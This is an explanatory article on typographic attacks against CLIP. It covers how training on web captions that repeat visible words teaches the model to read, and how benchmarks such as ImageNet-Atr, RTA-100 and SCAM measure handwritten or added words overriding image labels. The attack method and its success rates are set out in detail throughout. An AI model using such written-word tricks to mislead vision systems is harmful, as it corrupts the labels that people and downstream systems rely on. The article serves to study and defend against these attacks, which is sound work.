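# Written Words as a Shortcut in CLIP: Where It Comes From, How It Works and Why Standard Benchmarks Miss It

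## How CLIP labels an image, and what makes a cue a shortcut

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a vision model that OpenAI released in January 2021. It measures how well a picture and a piece of text match, and people use it to label photographs, search image collections and supply the visual part of larger systems. But it will mislabel a Granny Smith apple as an iPod if someone sticks a handwritten "iPod" note on the apple.

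Goh, Olah and colleagues published that finding on 4 March 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, an article about the units inside CLIP's image network. According to its list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed attacks that use writing. Chelsea Voss then tested the idea and found the cases that work "in the wild". OpenAI called these typographic attacks in its post about the work and remarked that they need only pen and paper.

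CLIP has no component built for reading. Whatever reading it does, it picked up in training.

### Training on pictures and their captions

Older image classifiers learn from pictures that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. The usual version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the field's standard test, has a thousand categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the list with ordinary text. They gathered 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

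Much text of this kind on the web is alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. It is hard to say how much of CLIP's training text is alt text, because Radford and colleagues mention only "publicly available sources" and OpenAI has not released the data. ALIGN, a similar model from Google, learned from over a billion pairs of images and alt text.

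CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image's pixels into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product. The result is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers often call this number the CLIP score of the image and the caption.

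The two networks do not interact before that final multiplication. A word painted on a shop window enters the image encoder as pixels, while a class name typed by a user goes through the text encoder. If their vectors end up similar, training made them so.

Training works on batches. Take $N$ images with their $N$ captions, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, and write $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ for their similarity. Of the $N^2$ possible combinations only $N$ are real pairs, and CLIP has to pick them out. The symmetric contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

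$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is called symmetric because it weights both directions equally. The scale $\alpha$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training adjusts $\alpha$ along with the model's other parameters, starting from 1/0.07, or about 14.3, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. With their batches of 32,768 pairs, a model that gave every option equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss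 would approach zero.

For the image-to-caption half of the loss, the derivative with respect to a single similarity $s_{ij}$ is $\frac{\alpha}{2N}p_{ij}$ for a wrong caption and $\frac{\alpha}{2N}(p_{ii}-1)$ for the right one, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $j$. A wrong caption that the model already finds implausible therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, and the wrong captions that matter most are those it still finds plausible. For a photograph of a jam jar, these are captions about other jars, and the model can lower the loss by using anything in the picture that distinguishes this jar's caption from theirs. The formula has no term for which part of the picture the model uses, so it could be the colour of the jam or the word on the lid.

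In *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, Gal (2021) argues that CLIP learns to ignore what people leave out of their captions. Someone who posts a photograph of their dog writes "I took a picture of my dog" wherever the dog is in the frame. Training pulls the vectors of all such photographs toward the vector of that sentence, so the image encoder learns to ignore the dog's position. By the same reasoning, the encoder has to register what captions regularly mention, and some captions (parrot captions) repeat a word visible in the picture.

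### From similarity to a label

CLIP can sort pictures into classes without any further training on those classes, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. It goes like this:

1. A user writes down the candidate classes and puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. The text encoder turns every sentence into a vector.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and CLIP computes its cosine similarity $s_k$ with each sentence $k$.
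4. CLIP multiplies the similarities by $\alpha$ and converts them into probabilities that add up to one, using the softmax function: $p_k = e^{\alpha s_k} / \sum_m e^{\alpha s_m}$. The class with the highest probability is the label.

This is the same task as in training, with class names in place of captions. Radford and colleagues put each name in a sentence because single-word captions were rare in the training data and because a bare name can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). For ImageNet, they averaged the vectors of 80 different sentences per class.

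CLIP can only return a name from the list it is given. It can mistake an apple with an "iPod" note on it for an iPod if "iPod" is on the list, as it is in ImageNet's thousand classes. If the user lists only fruit, the same note might still cause an error, but the answer will be a fruit.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two candidates. The similarities below are invented, and the scale is 100.

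| Picture | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 0.26 | 0.22 | 98% apple |
| Apple with the note | 0.25 | 0.28 | 95% iPod |

With two classes, the softmax gives the class with the higher similarity a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\alpha d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two similarities. A difference of 0.04 gives $1/(1+e^{-4})$, about 0.98, and a difference of 0.03 gives $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.95.

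In this example the note barely reduces the picture's similarity to "apple". The image vector still contains the apple, but its similarity to "iPod" is now slightly higher, and the scale turns that small margin into near-certainty. At the scale where training starts, the same similarities would give 64% apple without the note and 61% iPod with it. A high percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the apple remains in the vector. The percentage also depends on the list of candidate labels. Adding "note" as a third candidate, with a similarity of 0.27, lowers the probability of "iPod" to about 71%, although the picture is the same.

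### Patches, attention heads and the class token

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoder in two ways. Five of the original models use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Three use a vision transformer, as do most later models in the CLIP family.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. In the ViT-L/14 version, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, which makes 256 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. These 257 vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

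Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. For every position, a head computes weights over all the positions, forms a weighted average of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to that position's vector. One head might give most of its weight to neighbouring patches, while another picks up a particular kind of content wherever it appears. The layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token, then applies a linear projection and rescales the result to length 1 to produce the image's vector.

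A note that covers a dozen of the 256 patches can therefore change the label only if some heads carry information from those patches to the class token, either directly or through other patches. CLIP combines that information with everything else in the picture in a single vector, with no separate slots for the object and the writing on it. Because the vector always has length 1, whatever the note adds tends to reduce the apple's contribution.

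### A cue is a shortcut relative to a task

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the actual task. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers often look for reliance on shortcuts by measuring worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the model handles worst.

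The definition fits CLIP a little awkwardly because CLIP trains on captions and has no single task. If a glass bottle has the words "olive oil" on it, the writing is excellent evidence of what the bottle contains, probably better than the colour of the liquid. But the writing is irrelevant to whether the bottle is round or square, and a model that let it influence that answer would be using a shortcut. So the same writing in the same picture can be good evidence or a shortcut, depending on the question. The Stroop test, which psychologists have long used, is similar. When the word "green" appears in blue ink, the right answer depends on whether the task is to read the word or name the colour.

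The words on a bottle don't strictly determine its contents either, since someone may have refilled it with something else. It seems more useful to ask how reliably the cue indicates the right answer in the setting where people will use the model. For example, labels are mostly accurate on supermarket products but much less reliable when someone is sticking notes on fruit.

Gal makes the same point about tasks with an example in which the encoder discards something useful. The caption "a black car in front of me" suits a dashcam picture whether the traffic light is red or green. If enough captions are like that, the encoder learns to discard the colour of the light, which a self-driving car needs. With written words, the encoder instead keeps information that many tasks don't require. In both cases, the captions determined what the vector would hold before anyone had chosen a task. Gal concedes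 that the dashcam example is simplified, since real captions vary in detail and training has to balance them.

### Reading, relying on reading, and being misled

CLIP's image encoder processes the writing and the object together in a single pass, so it does not literally "read first, look later", as *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) summed up its behaviour. The phrase also combines three properties that a model can have separately.

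One is the ability to read, which here means that the model's image vector contains enough information to tell which word is in the picture. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors without changing the network. In *Dyslexify* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, every test picture has two labels, one for the object and a different one for the word pasted onto it, and the researchers train a separate probe to predict each. If a probe can recover the word, the information is in the vector, but the word does not necessarily influence the label CLIP gives.

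CLIP relies on reading if changing only the written word in an image changes the probabilities it assigns to the labels. Comparing photographs with and without a paper note doesn't isolate the word's effect, because the note also hides part of the object and adds a yellow square. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) address this in *SCAM*, a collection of photographs of objects with handwritten notes. They make a second copy of each photograph and paint over the writing in the note's own colour, which removes the word but leaves the paper in the picture.

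Relying on a written word isn't always harmful. A note saying "apple" on an apple may well make a correct answer more confident, and with the bottle of olive oil, the user wants the model to rely on the label. A model is misled when relying on the word leads it to the wrong answer for the task. Suppose, in the invented example, that the note had raised the similarity to "iPod" only to 0.24, with "apple" at 0.25. The probability of "apple" would fall from 98% to 73%. The model would be reading the note and relying on it but would still answer correctly, so a test that counts only wrong answers would miss the effect.

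In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to an image, or to an object in front of the camera, to bring about the harmful case. The word becomes part of the image's embedded text, which is any writing visible in the pixels, whether the camera recorded it or someone added it afterwards. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or any programming. Goh and colleagues observe in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that six-year-olds could therefore use the method.

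Definitions of the attack differ slightly on what counts as success. Westerhoff and colleagues describe it as misleading text that leads to incorrect predictions, whereas *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) defines it as misclassification toward the written label. Goh and colleagues used the narrower definition in their automated test. They counted an attack as successful only if the top class changed to the target class, and they excluded images that CLIP had already put in that class. The attack success rate is the share of images that meet such a criterion.

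If a note saying "iPod" makes CLIP label an apple as a lemon, accuracy falls but the attack success rate does not rise. The choice of candidate labels can hide the difference between these two measures. Westerhoff and colleagues give CLIP only two labels for each picture, the object's name and the written word, so every wrong answer matches the writing. With a thousand ImageNet classes as candidates, CLIP can also choose a label that matches neither the object nor the writing.

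## How captions that repeat visible words teach CLIP to read

Reading lowers CLIP's loss because many web images contain words that their captions repeat, and a repeated word makes it easy to tell which caption belongs to which image.

### Why reading lowers the loss

Suppose a batch contains photographs of 200 similar white trainers, each with a caption that gives the shoe's model name. An encoder that only recognises trainers can rule out captions about anything else, but it can't choose among these 200. At best, it gives each a probability of 1/200. The image-to-caption loss on each pair is then $-\ln(1/200)$, or about 5.3, and the caption-to-image loss is the same.

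Now suppose each trainer has its name on the side and the caption repeats it. If reading the name makes the right caption's similarity higher than the other 199 by a difference $d$, the loss on the pair becomes

$$\ln\left(1+199\,e^{-\alpha d}\right)$$

With the scale $\alpha$ at 100, a difference of 0.05 brings the loss down to 0.85, and a difference of 0.1 brings it below 0.01. Reading only part of the text also helps. If ten of the trainers share a brand and the encoder can read only the brand, it can narrow the choice to ten captions, which lowers the loss to ln 10, about 2.3.

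Real batches probably don't often contain 200 near-identical trainers. Under the limit that Radford and colleagues set on pairs per search term, an average batch has at most about 1.6 pairs from any one term, so the 200 trainers would have to come from more than a hundred terms (brands, sports, colours and so on). But small groups of look-alikes matter too. Five of them leave a loss of ln 5, about 1.6, which can be well above the average over all pairs by the end of training. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.87 for one of its CLIP models, measured on batches of about 32,000 pairs with no writing in the images.

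The same experiment gives fairly direct evidence that models lower the loss by reading. Cao and colleagues at Apple found writing in about 40% of their 1.1 billion training images. They tested trained models on 100 batches from the full data and 100 batches of pairs without writing. Models trained on the full data had a lower loss on the full batches than on the text-free ones, but a model trained on the same pairs with the writing blurred had a higher loss on the full batches. So the pairs with writing seem to be hard to match without reading and easy with it. The first result alone could just mean that pictures with writing tend to have more distinctive captions. Part of the blurred model's difficulty may come from the sharp writing in the test batches, which it had not seen in training.

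In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) created artificial examples of captions that repeat text visible in the image. They gave every photograph in two standard captioned collections, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, its own number. They overlaid that number on the photograph in handwritten digits and added it to the end of the captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

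When the test pairs also had numbers, both models matched images to captions perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning because it had learned to rely on the numbers in place of features it could already recognise.

As controls, Bleeker and colleagues put numbers only on the images or only in the captions. CLIP's scores didn't drop in either case, and VSE++'s dropped slightly only when the numbers were in the captions. Giving every pair the same number made no difference to CLIP either. The models depended more on the numbers when there were more distinct ones. Writing in an image therefore did little harm unless the caption repeated it and it helped to tell pairs apart. The setting is extreme, since every number identified its pair with certainty, and real captions are much less dependable.

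### How often web captions repeat the words in the image

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often web captions repeat the words visible in their images. They ran a text-spotting program on every image in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion images with English captions, and compared the words it found with the image's caption.

Their measure is the co-embedded text rate. Let $C$ be the set of different words in the caption and $T$ the set of different words that the program finds in the image. The rate is the number of shared words divided by the number of caption words:

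$$\text{rate} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

Lin and colleagues describe the rate as an "IoU" (intersection over union), which would mean dividing by all the different words in the caption or the image. But their algorithm divides only by the caption words, so their figures should be read that way.

One caption in their examples, "Denver Broncos Carbon Small Over Small Metal Acrylic Cut License Plate Frame", shares the words "Denver Broncos" with the picture. The caption has eleven different words, since "Small" occurs twice, so the rate is 2/11, or 0.18. If the picture also contained ten words that aren't in the caption, the rate would stay at 0.18, but intersection over union would fall to 2/21, or 0.10. The rate depends heavily on caption length. Another example, "Be Mine Wall Clock", also shares two words with its picture, but its rate is 0.5 because the caption has only four words.

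Any caption with a rate above zero counts as a parrot caption, so a shared "the" would be enough under the printed algorithm. Exact matching also misses many real repetitions, because the program may misread a letter or the word may have a comma attached in the caption. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculated a fuzzy version of the rate that tolerates small differences in spelling. Fuzzy matching can also pair different words, so the true rate may lie between the two.

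Of the 1.99 billion images, 54.6% contained text. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in its image by exact match and 30.5% by fuzzy match. Among images with text, the averages were 28.2% and 55.8%. Lin and colleagues also grouped the images by visual similarity, and every group contained some images with text, so the text isn't limited to book covers and posters.

In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues reported that over 90% of captions for images with text were parrot captions. In the conference version, they changed this to over 60% and added the underlying count. About 664 million images contain at least one word from their caption, which is 61% of images with text and 33% of all images. They also added that these captions repeat a word "precisely", so the earlier figure may have included near matches. The 61% figure is the better one to use because it follows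 from the published counts.

These counts don't show whether a model could have matched the image with its caption without reading. Maini and colleagues checked this by hand in *T-MARS* (2023), a paper about selecting training data, using a pilot sample of 500 LAION pairs. In 19.1% of the images, both the writing and the visual content matched the caption. Another 20.7% had matching writing but no useful visual content. With a sample this size, each percentage could be off by three or four points.

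The usual description of reading as a way to avoid looking at the object does not fit the 20.7%. A picture that consists of a slogan has no object to look at, and only the words link it to its caption, so a model can lower its loss on such pairs only by reading. In the other group, the 19.1%, it can do so either by reading or by recognising the content.

### Removing the words from the image

A caption can repeat a word in the image even if that word has little effect on the CLIP score. To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues removed text from images by filling it in with the surrounding colours, then recalculated the score with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the smallest of the original CLIP vision transformers. They made one set of copies with all the text removed and another with only the words repeated in the caption removed.

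Filling in part of a picture could lower the score even if the text didn't matter, because it destroys detail and leaves smudges. As a control, they filled in areas at random positions, borrowing the shapes from the text areas of other images. Lin and colleagues give these averages in the conference version:

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text, unaltered | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
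| All text removed | 0.297 |
| Random areas removed, shapes from all text | 0.326 |
| Repeated words removed | 0.299 |
| Random areas removed, shapes from repeated words | 0.334 |

Removing the repeated words lowered the score by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for the random control. Removing the rest of the text as well lowered it by only another 0.002. So nearly all of the effect comes from the words that the image and caption share, and very little comes from damage to the picture.

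At a scale of 100, a drop in the right caption's score from 0.334 to 0.299 cuts its odds against a given wrong caption by a factor of about 30, if the wrong caption's score stays the same. An image without its text may still match its own caption better than unrelated ones, but a caption with a close score would often match it better.

These are averages, and some images scored higher after the text was removed. Lin and colleagues show two examples, a bag with the name "EMILY" and a picture with a watermark, where the text had interfered with CLIP's matching of content that the caption did mention. The size of the text was a poor predictor of its influence. Large text was more likely to appear in the caption, but small text could also dominate the score.

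The test also has a bias that the random control doesn't correct. The builders of LAION discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, so the dataset contains a larger share of images whose text raised the score than an unfiltered sample of the web would. In such a sample, removing the text would probably have a smaller average effect.

### Training on selected pairs

The removal test was run on a model that had already been trained. To find out how parrot captions affect training, Lin and colleagues selected different subsets of LAION-2B and trained a new CLIP model on each, with the same settings. The subsets had 3 million or 12 million pairs, and the image encoders were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B). The zero-shot ImageNet accuracies for the 12-million-pair subsets are as follows.

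| Training subset | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.314 | 0.360 |
| No image has text | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Every image has text | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Every image has text, caption repeats none of it | 0.302 | 0.349 |
| Every image has text, rate of at least 0.3 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Every image has text, rate of 1 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

With text in every image, the ViT-B's accuracy fell from 0.314 to 0.129. There are at least two possible explanations. The text might cover objects and make the photographs harder to learn from, or the captions might reward the model for reading and do little to reward it for recognising anything else.

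The fourth row separates these explanations. Its images all contain text too, but accuracy was 0.302, almost the same as with random pairs. If clutter were the problem, accuracy should have been low there as well. This subset differs from the third row in that no caption repeats a word from its image (by exact match), so the model has to match the caption to something other than the writing. In the last row, where captions contain only words from the image, accuracy was 0.021, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among a thousand classes.

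ImageNet accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well a model reads. To test reading directly, Lin and colleagues rendered single words on plain backgrounds and measured the similarity each model assigned between the picture and the same word as a caption. Models trained only on images with text scored highest, ahead of models trained on random pairs and models trained on images without text. Models trained on more parrot captions were also better at matching real parrot captions to their images, but worse at matching captions to ordinary photographs without text.

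More repetition helped only up to a point, however. Models trained on subsets with a rate of 0.8 or 1 read no better than those trained on subsets with a rate of 0.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions with high rates tend to be short. A two-word caption can teach the model only two words at a time. They got models that read better by selecting the pairs whose CLIP score fell most after they removed the text from the images.

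### The filter that favours repeated words

LAION's builders used CLIP to filter the dataset. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), they collected images and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, scored every pair with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28.

Because repeated words raise the score, pairs with parrot captions are more likely to pass this filter. For example, the filter would discard an ordinary photograph that scores 0.27. A book cover whose artwork alone would score 0.26 would pass if its caption repeated the title and this added 0.037, the average effect in the removal test, for a total of 0.297. OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, then trains on the remaining pairs.

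Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP matches images to the words written in them more strongly than OpenAI's model, which was used to filter OpenCLIP's training data. On pictures of single words, the average cosine similarity between the picture and the correct word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for OpenAI's model. This comparison is a bit rough because cosine similarities from different models don't share a baseline. Using OpenCLIP to filter the next dataset could further strengthen the preference for captions that repeat visible words.

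A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the pairs that CLIP scored highest were the least useful for learning to recognise objects. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how far the CLIP score fell after they removed the repeated words. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had averaged 0.380 before the removal, but a ViT-B trained on 3 million of them reached an ImageNet accuracy of just 0.004. Pairs whose score rose had averaged 0.326, and training on them gave an accuracy of 0.079.

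Lin and colleagues examined two other datasets that help show how much of the repetition comes from the filter and how much was already on the web. CC12M (Conceptual 12M) was built with hand-written rules and no CLIP model. MMC4 (Multimodal C4) consists of longer web texts with images, and CLIP was used to match each image to a passage.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
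| Average rate, exact match | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Average rate, fuzzy match | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Exact match, images with text only | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Fuzzy match, images with text only | 55.8% | 43.0% | 31.3% |

The rows for CC12M and MMC4 differ from the paper as printed, where the middle two figures in each row appear to be swapped. An image without text has a rate of zero, so the average over all images must equal the average over images with text multiplied by the share of images with text. For CC12M, 16.75% times 37.06% gives 6.21%, which is the printed overall rate, but the paper lists 16.75% as the overall fuzzy rate. MMC4 shows the same pattern, while the figures for LAION-2B are consistent as printed.

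CC12M has less repetition than LAION-2B, as one would expect if the filter matters. But among its images with text, 43% of caption words have a fuzzy match in the image. No CLIP model helped choose those pairs, so most of the repetition in CC12M must come from the way people caption pictures on the web. MMC4 isn't evidence for or against the filter. Its builders used CLIP, yet it has the lowest rates, most likely because its texts are much longer than LAION's captions and the rate is the number of matches divided by the number of words.

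Lin and colleagues conclude that CC12M is "not significantly biased towards parrot captions", but their results seem to support a slightly weaker claim. Removing the repeated words lowered the mean CLIP score over the whole dataset from 0.302 to 0.289, which looks small next to the drop in LAION-2B. But only 37% of the images have any text. If the other images kept their scores, the average drop for an image with text was about 0.035, nearly as large as the 0.037 in LAION-2B. This estimate is approximate because there is no random control for CC12M.

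Training on CC12M gave similar but milder results. With 3 million pairs, the ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy was 0.142 when it was trained on random pairs and 0.113 when every image contained text, a loss of about a fifth. The loss with the same number of LAION-2B pairs was about three fifths. Reading test scores also rose with the share of training images that contained text, from 0.096 with none to 0.127 with random pairs and 0.148 with text in every image. CC12M was not filtered with a CLIP model, so a model can begin to learn to read without such filtering.

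At a larger scale the effect is much stronger. Lin and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained on unfiltered web pairs from DataComp, a project for comparing ways to select training data. The model trained on 128 million pairs scored 0.268 on the reading test, and the one trained on 1.28 billion scored 0.338, above OpenAI's 0.317. OpenAI's model also can't have learned to read through this kind of loop, because no earlier CLIP existed to filter its data. The loop probably strengthens reading in models trained on LAION, but web captions seem to be enough for a model to start reading without it.

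### Are the captions the cause?

Lin and colleagues believe that CLIP learned to read from parrot captions. They contrast this with emergence, in which an ability appears once a model is large enough. There is a good argument for their view even without the experiments, because Radford and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch. The image encoder could have learned to match a certain arrangement of letters with the word "iPod" only from the captions.

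But CLIP can also learn this from captions that don't repeat the word. If pictures with "Nike" on them often have captions about running shoes, the encoder can learn to connect those letters with shoes. These pairs have a rate of zero, so they belong to the subset without repeated words. The experiments don't show how much of CLIP's reading comes from literal repetition and how much from looser associations like this one.

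It is also uncertain how far these findings, which come from other datasets, apply to OpenAI's original CLIP, because outsiders can't count the parrot captions in its training data. The way OpenAI collected that data suggests there were many, which makes the explanation plausible for the original model too. The search terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, along with the titles of frequently searched articles. These titles presumably include many films, books and products, and pictures of these tend to show the title.

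When Lin and colleagues selected pairs by their captions for the subset experiments, they also changed the mix of pictures. A subset whose captions repeat visible words at a high rate will contain more posters and slogans and fewer photographs of dogs or chairs. Some of the fall in ImageNet accuracy must come from the missing photographs, and the experiments can't separate this from the effect of letting the model match images to captions by reading. Caption length also varies between the subsets.

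The runs are also small, with at most 12 million pairs compared with OpenAI's 400 million. The ViT-B trained on random pairs reached about half the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (0.314 against 0.633). A model with far more data might learn both to read and to recognise objects with less of a trade-off. The reading test also uses words on plain backgrounds, so it doesn't measure whether a word overrides an object.

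A cleaner experiment would keep the images fixed and rewrite the captions so that they no longer repeat the visible words, with the same length and level of detail. Cao and colleagues came closest by keeping the pairs and captions fixed and blurring only the writing in the images. Their model was less prone to follow misleading words than a comparable model trained on intact images, but more prone than one trained without the images that contained text. Their run, with 1.1 billion pairs, was also far larger than any of the subset experiments. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that matches between captions and visible words teach CLIP models to read. It is weaker on how much exact repetition contributes to the resulting errors.

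Later work mostly takes the explanation for granted. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) attribute the models' reliance on text to captions that repeat visible words, but they don't test this. Their attacks, which use logos and near-miss spellings, still worked on models trained on DataComp's more carefully selected image-caption pairs, so better selection in general doesn't remove the problem.

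Some newer datasets replace alt text with captions written by a model. The effect on repetition depends on what the model writes. A caption such as "a blue poster with white lettering" gives CLIP no reward for reading the words, while one that transcribes the lettering gives at least as much as alt text does. People who write careful alt text also transcribe words, since readers who can't see the image need them. One caption in Lin and colleagues' examples begins "Text reads:" and then copies the image's two lines of text.

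## How often written words override the picture

OpenAI's original CLIP models often label an image with a word written in it if that word is one of the options. Westerhoff and colleagues tested nine of these models on photographs of objects with a handwritten note beside them. Eight of the nine labeled most of the photographs with the written word instead of the object. Models from other developers were less affected. How often this happens also depends on the word, its legibility and the available labels.

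### The first measurements

The experiments in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* began with handwritten notes on a few household objects. These showed that the effect exists but not how common it is, so Goh and colleagues automated the test. They used a program to write the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, then counted how often RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet version of CLIP, switched to the target class. On one picture of a chihuahua, the word "pizza" cut the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised that of "pizza" to 83.7%.

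| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without any added text, the model labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

These rates come from linear probes, not from zero-shot classification. The probe had learned ImageNet's classes from labelled photographs, so the text encoder played no part and no class name entered the calculation. The word "trash" still moved nearly every picture into the class for waste containers, although the class name doesn't contain it. The image encoder must therefore give the written word a vector that resembles those of photographs of bins. (Some of ImageNet's training photographs also contain writing, which may have taught the probe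 a few of these links directly.)

Most words would probably override the picture less often, because Goh and colleagues looked for texts that work well. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by checking what writing CLIP's multimodal neurons responded to, and "shark" by trying short class names. Eight copies of a word are also more than a typical photograph contains. But their criterion is strict, since only a switch to the target class counts. They describe the results as competitive with adversarial patches, which are stickers that an algorithm designs to fool a network, though the patch experiments used a different model.

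Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP the colour-naming task from the Stroop test. People are slower and make more mistakes when a word names a different colour from the one it is printed in. CLIP takes the same time on every picture, so the conflict can only appear as errors, and its error rate was very high. The writing can't have covered up the right answer, because the task is to classify the colour of the letters themselves. But this is an extreme case, because the picture contains little besides that colour to support the right answer.

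### How later test sets work

Later researchers wanted to measure how often ordinary words override the picture, using test sets that others could reuse. They either added words to existing pictures with a program or photographed real objects with real labels.

Cao and colleagues used a program to build ImageNet-Atr (ImageNet with Adversarial Text Regions). It contains all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, each with one word added at a random position. The word is the name of the class that CLIP is most likely to confuse with the right one. To find that class, they ran OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 1% of the images and looked at its mistakes. If the model made no mistakes on a class, they chose the class whose name had the most similar text vector.

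One per cent of the images is only 500, and a model with 68% accuracy gets about 160 of them wrong. There are a thousand classes, so for more than 80% of them the word must have come from the similarity between names. This probably makes the test harder for the model than one with random words. A photograph of a duck is already closer to "goose" than to "pizza", so a smaller shift is enough to change the prediction.

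On ImageNet-Atr, written words cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by more than half, from 68.35% to 31.65%. An open-source model of the same design, trained on LAION data, fell from 66.99% to 29.35%. A larger model didn't help much. Cao and colleagues' own ViT-L/14, trained on all of their 1.1 billion pairs, lost 34 points, and their ViT-B/16 lost 33.

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) added a randomly chosen wrong class name to each image in ten datasets, varying the font, size, colour and position. The average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. On ImageNet it fell from 62.0% to 39.1%, a smaller drop than on ImageNet-Atr, as one would expect with random words. The comparison is loose because the models and the appearance of the text also differ.

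The lowest score was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, where accuracy fell from 43.0% to 4.9%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the writing must have steered the model toward wrong answers. If it had only made the images harder to recognise, accuracy should have stayed near 10% or above.

Azuma and Matsui tested real objects with RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs they took across 100 categories. Each photograph shows an object with a tag that names a different object from the set, such as a frisbee with a tag saying "pen". They varied the lettering, the ink and tag colours, and the camera's distance from the object, which ranged from 10 centimetres to 2 metres. ViT-B/32 labelled 47.2% of the photographs correctly. RTA-100 has no matching photographs without the words, so this result doesn't show how much the words lowered accuracy.

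SCAM is slightly larger and much more varied. It has 1,162 photographs covering 660 objects and 206 words, which nine people took with their own phones in homes, shops and streets. The word on the note has nothing to do with the object. Some words are ordinary nouns, while others matter in traffic, such as "pedestrian" or "no left turn". Westerhoff and colleagues made one set of copies with the writing painted over and another with the same words put back in a printed font, in the colour of the original ink.

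SCAM's two-label format could exaggerate the effect if the model would often have picked a third label from a longer list. Both research groups ran OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on RTA-100, which gives some idea of how much this matters. The model scored 47.2% with all the categories as candidates and 51.4% with only two labels per picture. The gap is approximate because the two groups worded their prompts differently, but it suggests that in most of the failures with the full list, the model scored the written word higher than the object.

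### Separating the writing from what it covers

A word added to a picture also hides part of it, so some of the 37-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Atr could come from hidden features such as beaks and wheels. Accuracy alone can't show how much.

SCAM provides one control by including copies of its images in which the word is painted over but the paper remains. OpenAI's models scored between 96.5% and 99.2% on these copies and between 32.0% and 60.8% on the originals, so the writing must account for almost all of the difference.

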